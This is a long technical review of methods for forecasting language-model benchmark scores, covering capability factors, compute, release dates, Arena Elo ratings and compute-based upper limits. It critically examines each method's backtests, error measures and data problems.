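Compute predicted scores better when they were averaged over many tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of the more difficult BIG-Bench tasks, Ruan and colleagues found to their surprise that compute gave reasonable predictions. They suggest that averaging removes much of the noise in individual tasks, which fits Owen's finding that aggregate scores are more predictable than single-task scores. However, compute still did not predict the Phi models' scores well, and the capability factors followed the trend more closely. The factors'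 advantage in the table above comes from four individual tasks and is unlikely to be as large on every benchmark.

A pooled compute curve is also a fairly weak baseline because it ignores differences in efficiency between model families. Fitting a separate curve for each family would remove these differences, but most families have too few models. Ruan and colleagues found that a single-family curve typically needs at least five models and was unreliable even then. They tried Qwen1.5 on two of the tasks and OPT on two others, and each family's curve extrapolated well on one task and badly on the other.

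The size of the held-out group made little difference to the ranking. Ruan and colleagues moved the cutoff to vary the test set from 60% of the models down to 5%, and on the emergent tasks they also tried holding back models by accuracy instead of compute. Across these tasks and both kinds of cutoff, three components had a much lower overall error than compute or model size in seven of eight comparisons. Three components were also the most reliable choice overall. Ruan and colleagues chose three partly because it gave the best predictions in most of their experiments, so the test results had some influence on the method they were testing. The results are also weaker evidence for forecasts from PC-1 alone, because they come from using all three components together.

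### Predicting GPT-4 as an agent

The factors can also be used for models whose training compute is unpublished, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. Ruan and colleagues recalculated the factors for models trained to follow instructions and used them to predict the models' scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, which test whether a model can carry out tasks over many steps, such as operating software. They held back the top 10% of models on each benchmark. The RMSE was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and about 6 on AgentBoard.

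The test sets were very small. AgentBoard's contained only GPT-4, so the 6-point error comes from a single model. When Ruan and colleagues held back the top 20% of models on AgentBench, the curve somewhat underestimated the strongest models but still followed the general trend. These results suggest that ordinary benchmarks carry a lot of information about performance on agent tasks, but there are too few results to establish how accurate such predictions usually are.

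### The preregistered test

Ruan and colleagues tested the formulas they had published in May 2024 on 20 newer models from eight families, including Qwen2, Gemma 2, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 405B, then among the most capable open models. They ran each model on the original benchmarks, calculated its capability factors with the old weights, and put those factors into the published formulas.

Ruan and colleagues report that the predictions on the four emergent tasks were also accurate for the new models, including Llama 3.1 405B. Their main graphs show the new models as separate points but without a separate error, so it is hard to say whether the predictions were as accurate as in the first test. Still, these results are stronger evidence than the original holdout, because nobody could have tuned the formulas to the new models.

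The clearest failure was on GSM8K, where Ruan and colleagues had made predictions for three prompting methods. With "naive" prompting, the model saw a few example questions and had to answer directly. With chain-of-thought prompting, the examples included worked reasoning, so the model reasoned before answering. With the third method, the model produced five chains of reasoning and combined their answers. The predictions for naive prompting were somewhat off, although they still followed the trend and were more accurate than predictions based on compute. The predictions for the other two methods were reasonable.

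Outside the preregistered test, the curve also failed to match the rise in scores on a task in which models convert text into the International Phonetic Alphabet. Ruan and colleagues suspect that none of the original benchmarks tests the necessary skill well. If so, the method has a general limitation, because three components can explain 97% of the variation in eight benchmarks and still miss what a ninth measures.

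The formulas give another reason for caution. The one for three-digit subtraction gives by far the most weight to XWinograd, a benchmark of pronoun puzzles, followed by HumanEval. There is no obvious reason for skill with pronouns to matter so much for subtraction. The formula may work because XWinograd and subtraction scores happen to rise together among these models, and a later model with different training data could break that connection. Contamination could also break it. If a benchmark's questions appear in a model's training text, the model's factors rise without any real gain in ability, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for this.

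### A factor is not available before the model exists

The comparison between the factors and compute was unequal, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training starts but can't know its factors until somebody has trained the model and run it on the other benchmarks. For the preregistered test, Ruan and colleagues published a rule in May 2024 for converting Llama 3.1 405B's future scores on the original benchmarks into scores on other tasks. Nobody in that test predicted the model's scores from its size or training budget.

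Such a rule can save the cost of an expensive evaluation, or show whether a new benchmark measures anything that older ones do not. But it does not predict how a model will perform before it is built. Ruan and colleagues clarified this in July 2024, stressing that their predictions rest on benchmark scores, not training compute.

A real forecast must also estimate the future model's factors from its planned compute. If the model's family already has several members, a forecaster could extend the family's straight line between compute and PC-1 to the larger model, then put the result into the sigmoid. The forecast would include the errors from both steps. This method doesn't work for a new family, because it has no earlier models to fit the line to.

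Maia Polo and colleagues designed Sloth for families that have only one or a few small models. It assumes that a few underlying skills grow with model size and training data, with an efficiency that varies by family, so the scores of a family's smaller models help to predict those of a larger, untested one. One small model is enough to place a family's whole line if families differ only in their starting level. It is not enough if they also differ in slope, as the PC-1 lines for Llama-2 and OPT do, because the slope can't be estimated from a single model.

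### Predicting new releases in 2025

The models that Ruan and colleagues tested are now old. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), from Microsoft Research, collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, including many recent tests of reasoning, programming and work as an agent. Developers report different benchmarks for different models, so only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score.

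In the parts of the table with no gaps, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation. The first again resembles general ability and has the same sign on all 133 benchmarks. The second separates models that are relatively stronger at programming and long documents from those that are relatively stronger at competition mathematics and web search.

Their method, BenchPress, converts percentage scores to logits and puts all benchmarks on a common scale. It then predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

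x̂ = x̄ + (x̄_m − x̄) + (x̄_b − x̄) + u_m · v_b

The first term is the average over the whole table. The next two adjust for how strong the model is and how high scores on the benchmark tend to be. In the last term, u_m and v_b are two numbers each, and together they capture whether the model is unusually good or bad at that kind of benchmark. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores at random, the median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 when predicting the benchmark's average.

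This random test is mostly interpolation, so they also ran one with date cutoffs. They chose 27 models released between January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) and November 2025 (GPT-5.1). For each, they fitted BenchPress only to earlier models, gave it one, five or ten of the new model's scores, and used it to predict the rest. They repeated this ten times, revealing different scores each time.

| Model | Published scores | Older models in the fit | Median error in points, 1 known score | 5 known scores | 10 known scores |
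|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 | 23 | 12.0 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 27 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 52 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 56 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Median of all 27 | | | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 was hard to predict because it was an early reasoning model and BenchPress was fitted to only 23 older models. With one known score, BenchPress missed DeepSeek-R1's other scores by a median of 12.0 points, an error too large to be of much use. The median error fell to 3.7 points when ten scores were known.

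Some of that improvement comes from how the error is calculated. Zeng and Papailiopoulos count each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Ten of DeepSeek-R1's 40 errors are therefore zero, so the median of all 40 is about the 33rd percentile of the 30 real errors. For Grok 3 Beta, ten of the 21 errors are zero, so the reported median of 0.5 is roughly the smallest of the other eleven. The results are more trustworthy for models with many published scores. Three of the 27 models have more than 60, and their median errors with ten known scores were 4.2, 4.2 and 5.7 points. The true error after ten known scores is therefore probably closer to 5 points than to 2.6.

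A median also hides large misses. In the random test, an interval meant to contain the true score 90% of the time had to be about 27 points wide. BenchPress is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a mediocre one on most benchmarks, but a developer who needs to know whether a model has crossed a threshold would still have to run the benchmark.

The relations between benchmarks also change over time. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of the newest third of their models better from the middle third than from the oldest third. A formula fitted in 2024 would therefore probably become less accurate with each new generation of models, even if someone ran the new models on all the necessary benchmarks.

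Zeng and Papailiopoulos also applied Ruan and colleagues' method to their own table. In the random test, its median error was 5.9 points, compared with 4.6 for BenchPress. The method was at a disadvantage because it needs scores on the same few benchmarks for every model, and the table has many gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider it the better tool for predicting a model stronger than every model in the fit, which BenchPress was not designed to do. Their date cutoffs do not consistently test this either, because some later models, such as GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5 nano, are small, cheap models that came out after much stronger ones. BenchPress also does not use compute, so its results cannot show whether factors still beat compute for the models of 2025.

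## Does compute, release date or a capability factor best predict frontier scores?

A forecaster can predict a future model's capability factor from the compute its developer is likely to use or from its likely release date. Pimpale and colleagues tested both options and compared them with predicting the score directly. Their errors on frontier models were smallest when they used the release date to predict a factor and the factor to predict the score. But the test was small, and several of the differences between methods are too small to mean much.

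### Six ways to reach a score

The test used 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ran models under the same conditions. All 38 are open-weight models, which anyone can download. The benchmarks were

- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer
- BIG-Bench Hard
- the most difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions
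- GPQA, graduate-level science questions
- MuSR, reasoning puzzles set in long stories
- MMLU-Pro.

Pimpale and colleagues predicted each of the last three of their four release-date groups from all the models in earlier groups.

Two of the six methods are direct. They treat the score as a sigmoid of one input x, which is either the logarithm of compute or the release date:

y = σ(a + b x)

The other four go through a capability factor k. This is either PC-1 or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. A straight line predicts the factor from the input, and a sigmoid turns the factor into a score:

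k = c + d x

y = σ(a + b k)

Substituting the line into the sigmoid gives y = σ((a + bc) + bd x), which is another sigmoid of x, so a two-step method can't produce any curve that a direct method couldn't. The methods differ only in which data determine the curve's position and steepness. A direct frontier fit estimates both from the few models at the frontier of a single benchmark. A two-step fit can also use models behind the frontier to estimate how the factor relates to the score. Pimpale and colleagues say that predicting the factor separately partly makes up for the shortage of frontier models.

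### When the predictor is already known

The first test covered only the last step. It gave each curve the held-out model's actual PC-1, Elo rating, compute or release date, and included all the held-out models, not just those at the frontier.

| Predictor | RMSE | Available before the model exists? |
|---|---|---|
| PC-1 | 0.068 | No |
| Elo | 0.080 | No |
| Log compute | 0.102 | Roughly, from the developer's plans |
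| Release date | 0.146 | Roughly, from the developer's plans |

Release date was the worst predictor, with an error of almost 15 percentage points. Developers often publish small and large models on the same day, and a curve based on date predicts the same score for all of them. A curve based on compute can at least predict different scores for small and large models. The two factors do better still because they measure what a finished model can do, as Ruan and colleagues had also found with their three components.

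PC-1 had an advantage over Elo that may not carry over to other benchmarks. Pimpale and colleagues left the target benchmark out of PC-1, but the other five were on the same leaderboard and were run with the same testing software. If a developer had tuned a model for that kind of test, PC-1 would reflect it, while Elo, which is based on votes from people chatting with the model, might not.

### When everything has to be predicted

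The second test was closer to a real forecast. It started from compute or date alone and measured the error only on frontier models.

| Starting point | Direct | Through PC-1 | Through Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log compute | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.197 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.082 | 0.095 |

The two tables' results for release date seem to conflict. It was clearly the worst predictor in the first test, but the two best methods in the second test both start from it.

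Most of the change comes from which models the tests include. The second test covers only frontier models, so it leaves out a small model released alongside a much better large one. The models that remain at any one time are closer in ability, which makes release date a better predictor of their scores. The direct error for date fell from 14.6 points on all models to 12.5 on frontier models, while the error for compute rose from 10.2 to 11.9. Compute alone still had the lower error, but only by 0.6 points.

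Release date became the better predictor only when combined with a capability factor. Using date to predict PC-1, and PC-1 to predict the score, cut the error by about a third, from 12.5 points to 8.2. Since the two-step formula has the same shape as the direct one, this gain must come from a better estimate of the curve's constants. That would make sense if the frontier on a single benchmark is noisy. One model with a high score on MuSR by chance can distort the direct curve for MuSR, but it has much less effect on a factor that combines five other benchmarks.

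Compute through Elo was by far the worst method, with an error of nearly 20 points. One likely reason is that people's votes depend a good deal on how developers fine-tune a model, and the compute estimate leaves fine-tuning out. A recent small model can therefore get a higher rating than an older model trained with several times the compute. A line from compute to Elo fitted to older models would underestimate the newer model's rating, and the sigmoid would carry that error into the predictions for all six benchmarks.

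### Two different frontiers

The errors in the two rows of the table also refer to different frontiers, one relative to models with less compute and the other relative to earlier models. The first is useful for predicting the best score achievable with a given training budget, and the second for predicting the best score that anyone will have reached by a given date.

Four invented models show how far apart the two frontiers can be.

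| Model | Release | Compute (FLOP) | Score | On the date frontier? | On the compute frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 10²⁴ | 50% | Yes | No |
| B | April | 10²³ | 40% | No | Yes |
| C | July | 10²⁵ | 65% | Yes | Yes |
| D | October | 2 × 10²³ | 55% | No | Yes |

Model D is an efficient small model. It doesn't join the date frontier, because C had already scored higher. It does join the compute frontier, where it replaces A, because it scores higher than A with a fifth of the compute. A well-trained small model can therefore remove earlier models from the compute frontier at any time, but not from the date frontier, where each model is compared only with those released before it.

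This makes the test harder for compute. A compute curve drawn through A and B before October would predict about 43% for D and miss by 12 points, while a forecaster using dates would not have to predict D. The errors for compute and date may therefore come from partly different sets of models, and date may owe some of its advantage to an easier set.

### The case for release date, and against it

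Predictions based only on compute leave out improvements in method. Suppose a model's ability rises by 1 unit with every tenfold increase in compute and by 0.4 units a year through better data and training techniques. If the most compute anyone uses grows tenfold every two years, the best models improve by 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 units a year. A line fitted to release dates includes the whole 0.9 without separate measurements of the two parts, while a compute curve fitted to one year's models would leave out the 0.4.

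Pimpale and colleagues also point out that forecasters know the release dates of frontier models but not their training compute. Their backtest avoided this problem because all 38 models were open-weight, with known numbers of parameters and training tokens. For the leading closed models, a forecaster would have to guess both numbers, which would probably increase the compute methods' errors.

The main argument against using release date is that time itself does not improve models, so a date curve works only while spending and research continue at their old pace. If growth in compute halved in the invented example, the best models would improve by 0.65 units a year, and the date forecast would be too high by another 0.25 units each year. The forecaster could not correct this error, because a date curve does not separate the effects of compute and better methods. For the same reason, a developer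 or regulator could not use the curve to predict the results of a planned training run, such as the score of a model with ten times the compute.

Release dates are also partly business decisions. A company can hold back a finished model for months, so a curve fitted to release dates describes the models available to the public rather than those developers have built. The frontier in this backtest was even narrower because it included only open-weight models.

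The obvious compromise would be to predict the factor from compute and date together, but none of the six methods does this. It might not have worked anyway with so few frontier models. Compute and date tend to rise together at the frontier, so it would be hard to estimate how much each contributes.

### How much the ranking can bear

Splitting 38 models into four groups gives nine or ten per group, so the first prediction rested on that many models, only some of them at the frontier. If scores had no upward trend, ten models in random order would set about three record scores on average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9). A rising trend increases that number, but a direct curve in the first window may still have had only a handful of points to determine its two constants.

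A rough calculation shows which differences deserve attention. If n errors are independent and roughly normal, the standard error of an RMSE is about RMSE/√(2n). Suppose that each method made 30 predictions for frontier models. The comparisons would then look like this:

| Comparison | Difference in RMSE | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone and date alone | 0.006 | 0.3 |
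| Date through PC-1 and date through Elo | 0.013 | 0.8 |
| Date through PC-1 and compute through PC-1 | 0.023 | 1.3 |
| Date through PC-1 and date alone | 0.043 | 2.2 |
| Date through Elo and compute through Elo | 0.102 | 3.6 |

The number 30 is made up, and real errors are not independent, because a model that scores above its forecast on one benchmark often does so on others. This makes the evidence weaker than the table suggests. However, two methods that predict the same scores share some of their errors, which makes the difference between them more reliable. For forecasting the frontier, the backtest gives no reason to prefer compute alone to date alone, or PC-1 to Elo. It gives some reason to forecast a capability factor from date and then predict scores from that factor, and strong reason not to forecast Elo from compute and then predict scores from Elo.

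The short test windows are also a problem because they favour release date over compute. If the frontier on a benchmark rises by 24 points a year, it rises by only 4 points in two months. The trend would make a forecast of no progress wrong by about 4 points, which is half the error of the best method in the table. The test therefore barely checks whether the date line has the right slope. It can be harder on a compute curve, because a developer can release a model with many times the compute of earlier ones within the same two months. Neither table includes a "no change" forecast, although it would be a natural baseline for predictions this close to the data.

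### A faulty benchmark

One of the six benchmarks, MATH, also had serious scoring errors. The leaderboard's software marked an answer as correct only if the model introduced it with a set phrase, and even then it failed to recognise some correct answers. In ChuckMcSneed's forum thread *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, a user asked why this strong model scored so much lower than its base version. The leaderboard's staff replied that the model did not use the expected phrase, so its answers did not count even when they were correct.

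According to Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the company replaced the leaderboard's scoring software and rescored all 3,751 submitted models. Scores rose by 4.66 points on average, more than doubling for the Qwen models and almost tripling for DeepSeek's.

The data that Pimpale and colleagues published still include a MATH score of 1% for Qwen2.5-72B, which is a marking error. If a curve predicted 40%, and if the first table pools the errors for about 28 held-out models on six benchmarks, this one score would add about 0.0009 to the mean squared error. That is about a fifth of PC-1's mean squared error of 0.0046.

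The same fault would have had a less visible effect in the frontier test, because a model that scores 1% is not at the frontier and would have dropped out of the MATH comparison. The faulty scores also entered PC-1 when it was used to predict the other five benchmarks. They did not affect Elo as a predictor, so PC-1 might have done even better against Elo with correct scores.

### Elo as a capability factor

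Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows a user two answers to the same prompt from unnamed models and asks which is better. The ratings summarise these votes on a scale borrowed from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the chance that A wins is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

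In chess, ratings change after every game because players improve or decline. In December 2023, Arena switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each language model's ability stays fixed. It uses the whole history of votes to find the ratings that make those results most likely. Arena then multiplies the ratings by 400 and adds 1,000, only so that they look like chess ratings.

Elo has two advantages over PC-1 for forecasting. It is available for closed models, even if their developers report scores on different benchmarks. It also has no maximum, whereas PC-1 is a weighted sum of percentage scores, so a straight line fitted to it will eventually predict a value that no model could reach. Progress in Elo is still not guaranteed to follow a straight line.

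Elo and PC-1 overlap but are not interchangeable. Among Pimpale and colleagues' models, the R² between them was 0.74, so about a quarter of the variation in one has no linear relation to the other. Style probably explains some of that remainder, because it can raise a model's Elo but not its score on a benchmark that checks only the final answer. When Arena adjusted its ratings for the length and formatting of answers, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

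### Ratings that depend on the day

Unlike a benchmark score, an Elo rating can change without a new test of the model, because it depends on the other models in the pool and on the votes Arena has counted so far.

In an early case, Arena rated the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version at 1152, which means the older one should win 57% of their matchups. Arena had removed the older version in June, so it had never been compared with models added later. At first, Arena could not tell whether people preferred the older version or whether its higher rating reflected a change in users and opponents. Arena then brought it back, and its results were still strong after 1,000 new votes, so the rating seems to have been about right.

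*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the site, argues that such comparisons can go wrong. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and mathematics and programming prompts also became more common. A model that leaves the site keeps a rating based on the older mix. The study simulated four models that were good at different tasks, then changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking of all four. In the simulation, one model won 90% of its contests against another on one task and 20% on the other. Because these differences are extreme, the simulation shows that the problem can occur but does not measure how large it is on the real site.

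The problem is more likely to affect the 38 models in this backtest than the leading commercial ones, because all 38 are open-weight. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that by spring 2025, Arena had retired or almost stopped showing 87.8% of open-weight models.

Ratings also vary by chance. In the same study, two identical copies of a model received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes that identical copies get substantially different scores. The margins of error were about 20 points each way, so the two ratings agree within their uncertainty, and a model with a 17-point lead would be expected to win only 52% of the time. Errors of this size hardly matter for a curve fitted to many models, but they matter more at the frontier, where a few points gained by chance can decide whether a model is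 counted.

Anyone who repeats the backtest today will start from different Arena scores. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began counting votes from a new source in May 2026. It also planned to add the same kind of votes from the previous two months, and warned that scores could shift slightly.

### Did the Elo ratings contain later information?

A strict backtest would use the Elo ratings as they stood at each cutoff. Pimpale and colleagues describe such a restriction only for PC-1. They list a single Elo rating per model, so the older models' ratings probably include votes from after the cutoff, including votes from contests against the models the curve was supposed to predict.

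The effect may well be small. If later votes raised or lowered all the older ratings by the same amount, the constants in the line and the sigmoid would offset the change, leaving the predicted scores unchanged. Only changes in the models' relative ratings could affect the forecast. But later votes should generally make those relative ratings more accurate, so Elo probably predicts somewhat better in the tables than it would have for a forecaster at the time.

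The later votes would have helped Elo, so they don't explain why it had a larger error than PC-1 in all three comparisons. They do weaken the evidence that predicting from date through Elo, with an error of 9.5 points, is better than predicting from date alone, with an error of 12.5 points. That matters because Pimpale and colleagues used the route through Elo for their published forecasts of 2026 scores. PC-1 did better in the backtest, but it requires every model to have scores on the same set of benchmarks.

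## Do compute-based upper limits hold for the next generation of open models?

Zhang and colleagues used thousands of open-weight models to estimate, for each level of training compute, the score that 98% of models do not exceed. This upper limit is less sensitive to one lucky or faulty result than a frontier of record-setting models, which depends on a handful of scores. Zhang and colleagues then checked whether models from the following months also stayed below the limit. It held on four of six benchmarks. On competition mathematics, newer models exceeded it too often, and on instruction following they did so at first.

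### A limit for post-trained models

Post-training is whatever developers do to a model after pre-training, such as fine-tuning it to follow instructions. Anyone can post-train an open-weight model, so the Open LLM Leaderboard (also the source of data for Pimpale and colleagues' backtest) contains hundreds of variants of popular base models. Zhang and colleagues assigned each variant the pre-training compute of its base model, so all the variants of Llama 3 8B are at the same point on the compute axis, even though their scores differ widely.

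Using the best score at each level of compute as the upper limit would be simple, but the best score tends to rise with the number of attempts, so a popular base model would look more capable just because more people had fine-tuned it. A single outlier can also set the limit. A model called Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on the hardest MATH problems, while the next best variants of the same small base model scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause but note that an isolated jump like this can come from overfitting to the benchmark or from leaked questions.

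They therefore estimated the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with a given compute do not exceed. They call the resulting curve a capability boundary, and gave it the form of a sigmoid with an adjustable floor and ceiling. Fitted to the whole leaderboard, it gives these limits for models with 10²⁴ FLOP:

| Benchmark | Estimated limit at 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 70.0% |
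| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% |
| MATH, hardest problems (Level 5) | 53.9% |
| MuSR | 53.5% |
| GPQA | 42.4% |

In a summary for general readers, Zhang and colleagues describe the boundary as the best performance "reliably achievable" with a given amount of compute. "Reliably" is too strong, since by definition only about one model in 50 scores above the boundary. On MATH, a curve fitted to the median of the same models reaches only about 21% at 10²⁴ FLOP. A team with excellent methods might well get near the boundary's 54%, but a developer planning a single training run shouldn't count on it.

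### The pinball loss

Least squares would put the curve through the middle of the scores. To get an upper limit, Zhang and colleagues used the pinball loss, which penalises a curve much more for being below a model's score than for being above it. If a model scores y and the limit at its compute is q, the loss is

0.98 × (y − q) if the model is above the limit

0.02 × (q − y) if the model is below it

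If the limit is 60%, a model that scores 70% adds 9.8 points to the loss, while one that scores 50% adds 0.2.

These weights push the curve to the 98% level. If five of 100 models with the same compute are above the limit, raising it by one point reduces the total weighted error by 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 for those five and increases it by 95 × 0.02 = 1.9 for the others, so the fit improves. If only one model is above the limit, the reduction is 0.98 and the increase is 1.98, so the limit should come down. The reduction and increase are equal when exactly two models are above the limit.

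The pinball loss has a sharp corner at zero, which makes it awkward to minimise by computer. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a smooth version, where r = y − q and scores are fractions:

ℓ(r) = (1/50) ln(1 + e^(50r)) − 0.02r

Smoothing has the same effect on the fitted limit as adding random noise, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, to every score before finding the 98% level, although they say it matters only in a narrow band around the limit. That much noise is large for GPQA, where scores run only from about 20% to 45%, so smoothing places the GPQA limit somewhat too high. Newer models can therefore improve a little without exceeding it.

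### Coverage error

Coverage is the share of models at or below the limit, and coverage error is that share minus the intended 98%. If 190 of 200 newer models are at or below the limit, coverage is 95% and the error is −3 percentage points. A negative error means more than 2% of models exceeded the limit. Zhang and colleagues calculated the error separately for several ranges of compute, because a limit that is too high for small models and too low for large ones could still have an overall error near zero.

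The measure is lopsided because the error can't exceed +2 points but could in principle reach −98. The error is +2 whenever no new model exceeds the limit, since coverage is then 100%. A limit 1 point above the best new model therefore gets the same error as a limit 30 points above it.

For this reason, a small coverage error does not show that a limit is useful. A forecaster who set the limit at 100% for every model would always have a coverage error of exactly 2 points. The pinball loss penalizes such a forecast because it increases with the distance between the limit and the scores below it. If the average score were 40%, a limit of 100% would have an average pinball loss of 0.012, more than twice that of the fitted sigmoid.

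### Three tests, each a few months ahead

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods: up to June 2024, July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted a limit to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. Each fit used only one period, whereas Pimpale and colleagues used expanding windows.

They compared the sigmoid with three alternatives. The first was a constant, which sets the same limit for all models. The second divided the compute range into bins and set a separate limit for each. The third was a spline, a curve that can bend in several places but never falls as compute rises. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks and three tests. Calibration error is the absolute value of the coverage error.

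| Type of limit | Calibration error, same period | Calibration error, next period | Pinball loss, next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.12 points | 3.60 points | 0.00623 |
| Bins | 1.66 points | 2.81 points | 0.00500 |
| Spline | 1.83 points | 2.41 points | 0.00492 |
| Sigmoid | 1.84 points | 2.21 points | 0.00493 |

Apart from a useless limit of 100%, the sigmoid had the lowest calibration error on newer models. Its error was only 1.39 points lower than the constant's, but its pinball loss was 21% lower. Knowing a model's compute therefore helped to set the limit, though less than one might expect given that compute in the data ranges over several orders of magnitude. The 100% limit had a calibration error of 2 points, slightly better than the sigmoid's, so the main evidence for using compute is the pinball loss.

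The results give little reason to prefer a sigmoid to another rising curve. The sigmoid's pinball loss was practically the same as the spline's, and their calibration errors differed by 0.2 points, which is small for an average over three tests. The sigmoid's main advantage is that it does about as well with fewer parameters.

The thousands of models also provide less information about compute than the same number of unrelated models would, because many share a base model. Zhang and colleagues list the base models with at least ten variants in a period. The first period had only ten such base models, and two of them, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, accounted for 299 of the 436 variants. The data can therefore give a good estimate of the limit at the compute of those two base models, but the shape of the curve elsewhere depends on far fewer models.

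### Where the limits held and where they moved

On BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the average coverage error stayed within about 2 points in all three tests. Fewer than 1% of newer models exceeded the predicted limits on these benchmarks, so the limits were, if anything, too high. The pinball loss also stayed fairly steady across the tests. This is better evidence of stability than the coverage error, because the loss would have risen if the limits had become much too high.

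The hardest MATH problems were the main exception. Across the three tests, about 5% of newer models exceeded the limit, when only 2% should have. On IFEval, far too many models exceeded the limit in the first test, but it held by the third. IFEval's limit therefore seems to have risen in 2024 and then settled, while MATH's continued to rise. Zhang and colleagues found the largest errors in a few ranges of medium to high compute.

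MATH and IFEval are also the two benchmarks on which post-training makes the most difference. The developers' original pre-trained models were already fairly close to the limit for their compute on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it on MATH and IFEval. Better post-training can therefore raise MATH and IFEval scores a great deal without increasing pre-training compute, which is what the horizontal axis shows.

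Zhang and colleagues also argue that compute predicts a model's potential after post-training better than it predicts the pre-trained model's own score. When they compared official pre-trained models with neighbouring amounts of compute, the model with more compute scored lower in 27% to 36% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Its upper limit after post-training was lower in only 5% or 6% of cases. But the comparison favours the upper limits, because the limit for a popular base model draws on dozens of variants and is therefore less affected by random differences than a pre-trained model's single score.

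Results from the leaderboard's previous version show that the stability of the limits depends on the choice of benchmarks. That version used ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA, WinoGrande and GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues again divided the models into four periods. The limits for several benchmarks, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA, rose substantially between the first and second periods, so a developer using the first period's limits for GSM8K would have badly underestimated the next models' scores. By the third period, the limits had stopped rising, and more compute brought little or no improvement on any benchmark except MMLU. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the benchmarks had become too easy or that their questions had leaked into training data.

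### New variants of old base models

Many of the test models were new variants of old base models, so "the next generation" is a somewhat misleading description of them. Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024, was still the most common base in the last period, with 197 variants. By a count from Zhang and colleagues' list, about 90% of the variants from January to March 2025 used a base model that was also listed for an earlier period.

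The tests therefore mainly show whether new post-training methods raised the limit for familiar base models. They show much less about improvements in pre-training, such as better data, which would let a new base model achieve more with the same compute. If those improvements are large, models could quickly exceed a limit fitted to old base models once developers switch to new ones.

In a further test that included some newer base models, Zhang and colleagues used the same procedure to run about 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard. The resulting dataset, Proteus-2k, has 2,450 rows on Hugging Face. It covers models from before and after the leaderboard's cutoff of 13 March 2025, up to the end of that year, and includes new families such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

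The limits fitted to the leaderboard stayed above the best new scores on five of the six benchmarks, with minor exceptions. This is encouraging, since the test reached up to nine months past the end of the leaderboard data. On MATH, several models from new families scored well above the limit. The limit there rose mostly for models with a lot of compute and hardly moved for those with little.

However, old base models dominated this collection too. A breakdown of 1,346 of the newly tested models lists 143 variants of one version of Mistral 7B and 124 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Only three of the 17 base models listed belong to families new to the leaderboard. All three are small (1 to 4 billion parameters), and together they account for 171 variants. Zhang and colleagues chose many of the test models by their number of likes on the site and picked recent releases from well-known laboratories by hand,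 so the collection is not a random sample of new models.

### From 3% to 94% on MATH

The most dramatic change comes from a separate analysis based on model size instead of compute. Zhang and colleagues combined the leaderboard data with their newer results and fitted a formula for the 98% limit:

ln(q/(1 − q)) = α + βx + φ(t) + δg + θxg

Here x is the logarithm of the number of parameters, t is the release date, and φ(t) is a smooth trend over time. The variable g is 0 for models released before the leaderboard's cutoff and 1 for later ones, so θ allows the effect of size to change after that date.

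| Benchmark | Limit for 13 billion parameters, earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

Part of the rise from 3% to 94% comes from extra compute, so the rise alone does not show that the compute curve failed. The formula fixes the number of parameters but not the compute, and developers came to train models of the same size on much more text. Training a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP with 2 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 15 trillion.

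On MMLU-Pro, the upper limit for models of a fixed size more than tripled, while the limit for a given amount of compute barely changed in the three tests. The comparison is rough because the size analysis covers a longer period, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from training small models with more compute. On MATH, the limit for a given amount of compute rose, so better methods must also have contributed. Reasoning models, which became common in 2025, are probably part of the explanation.

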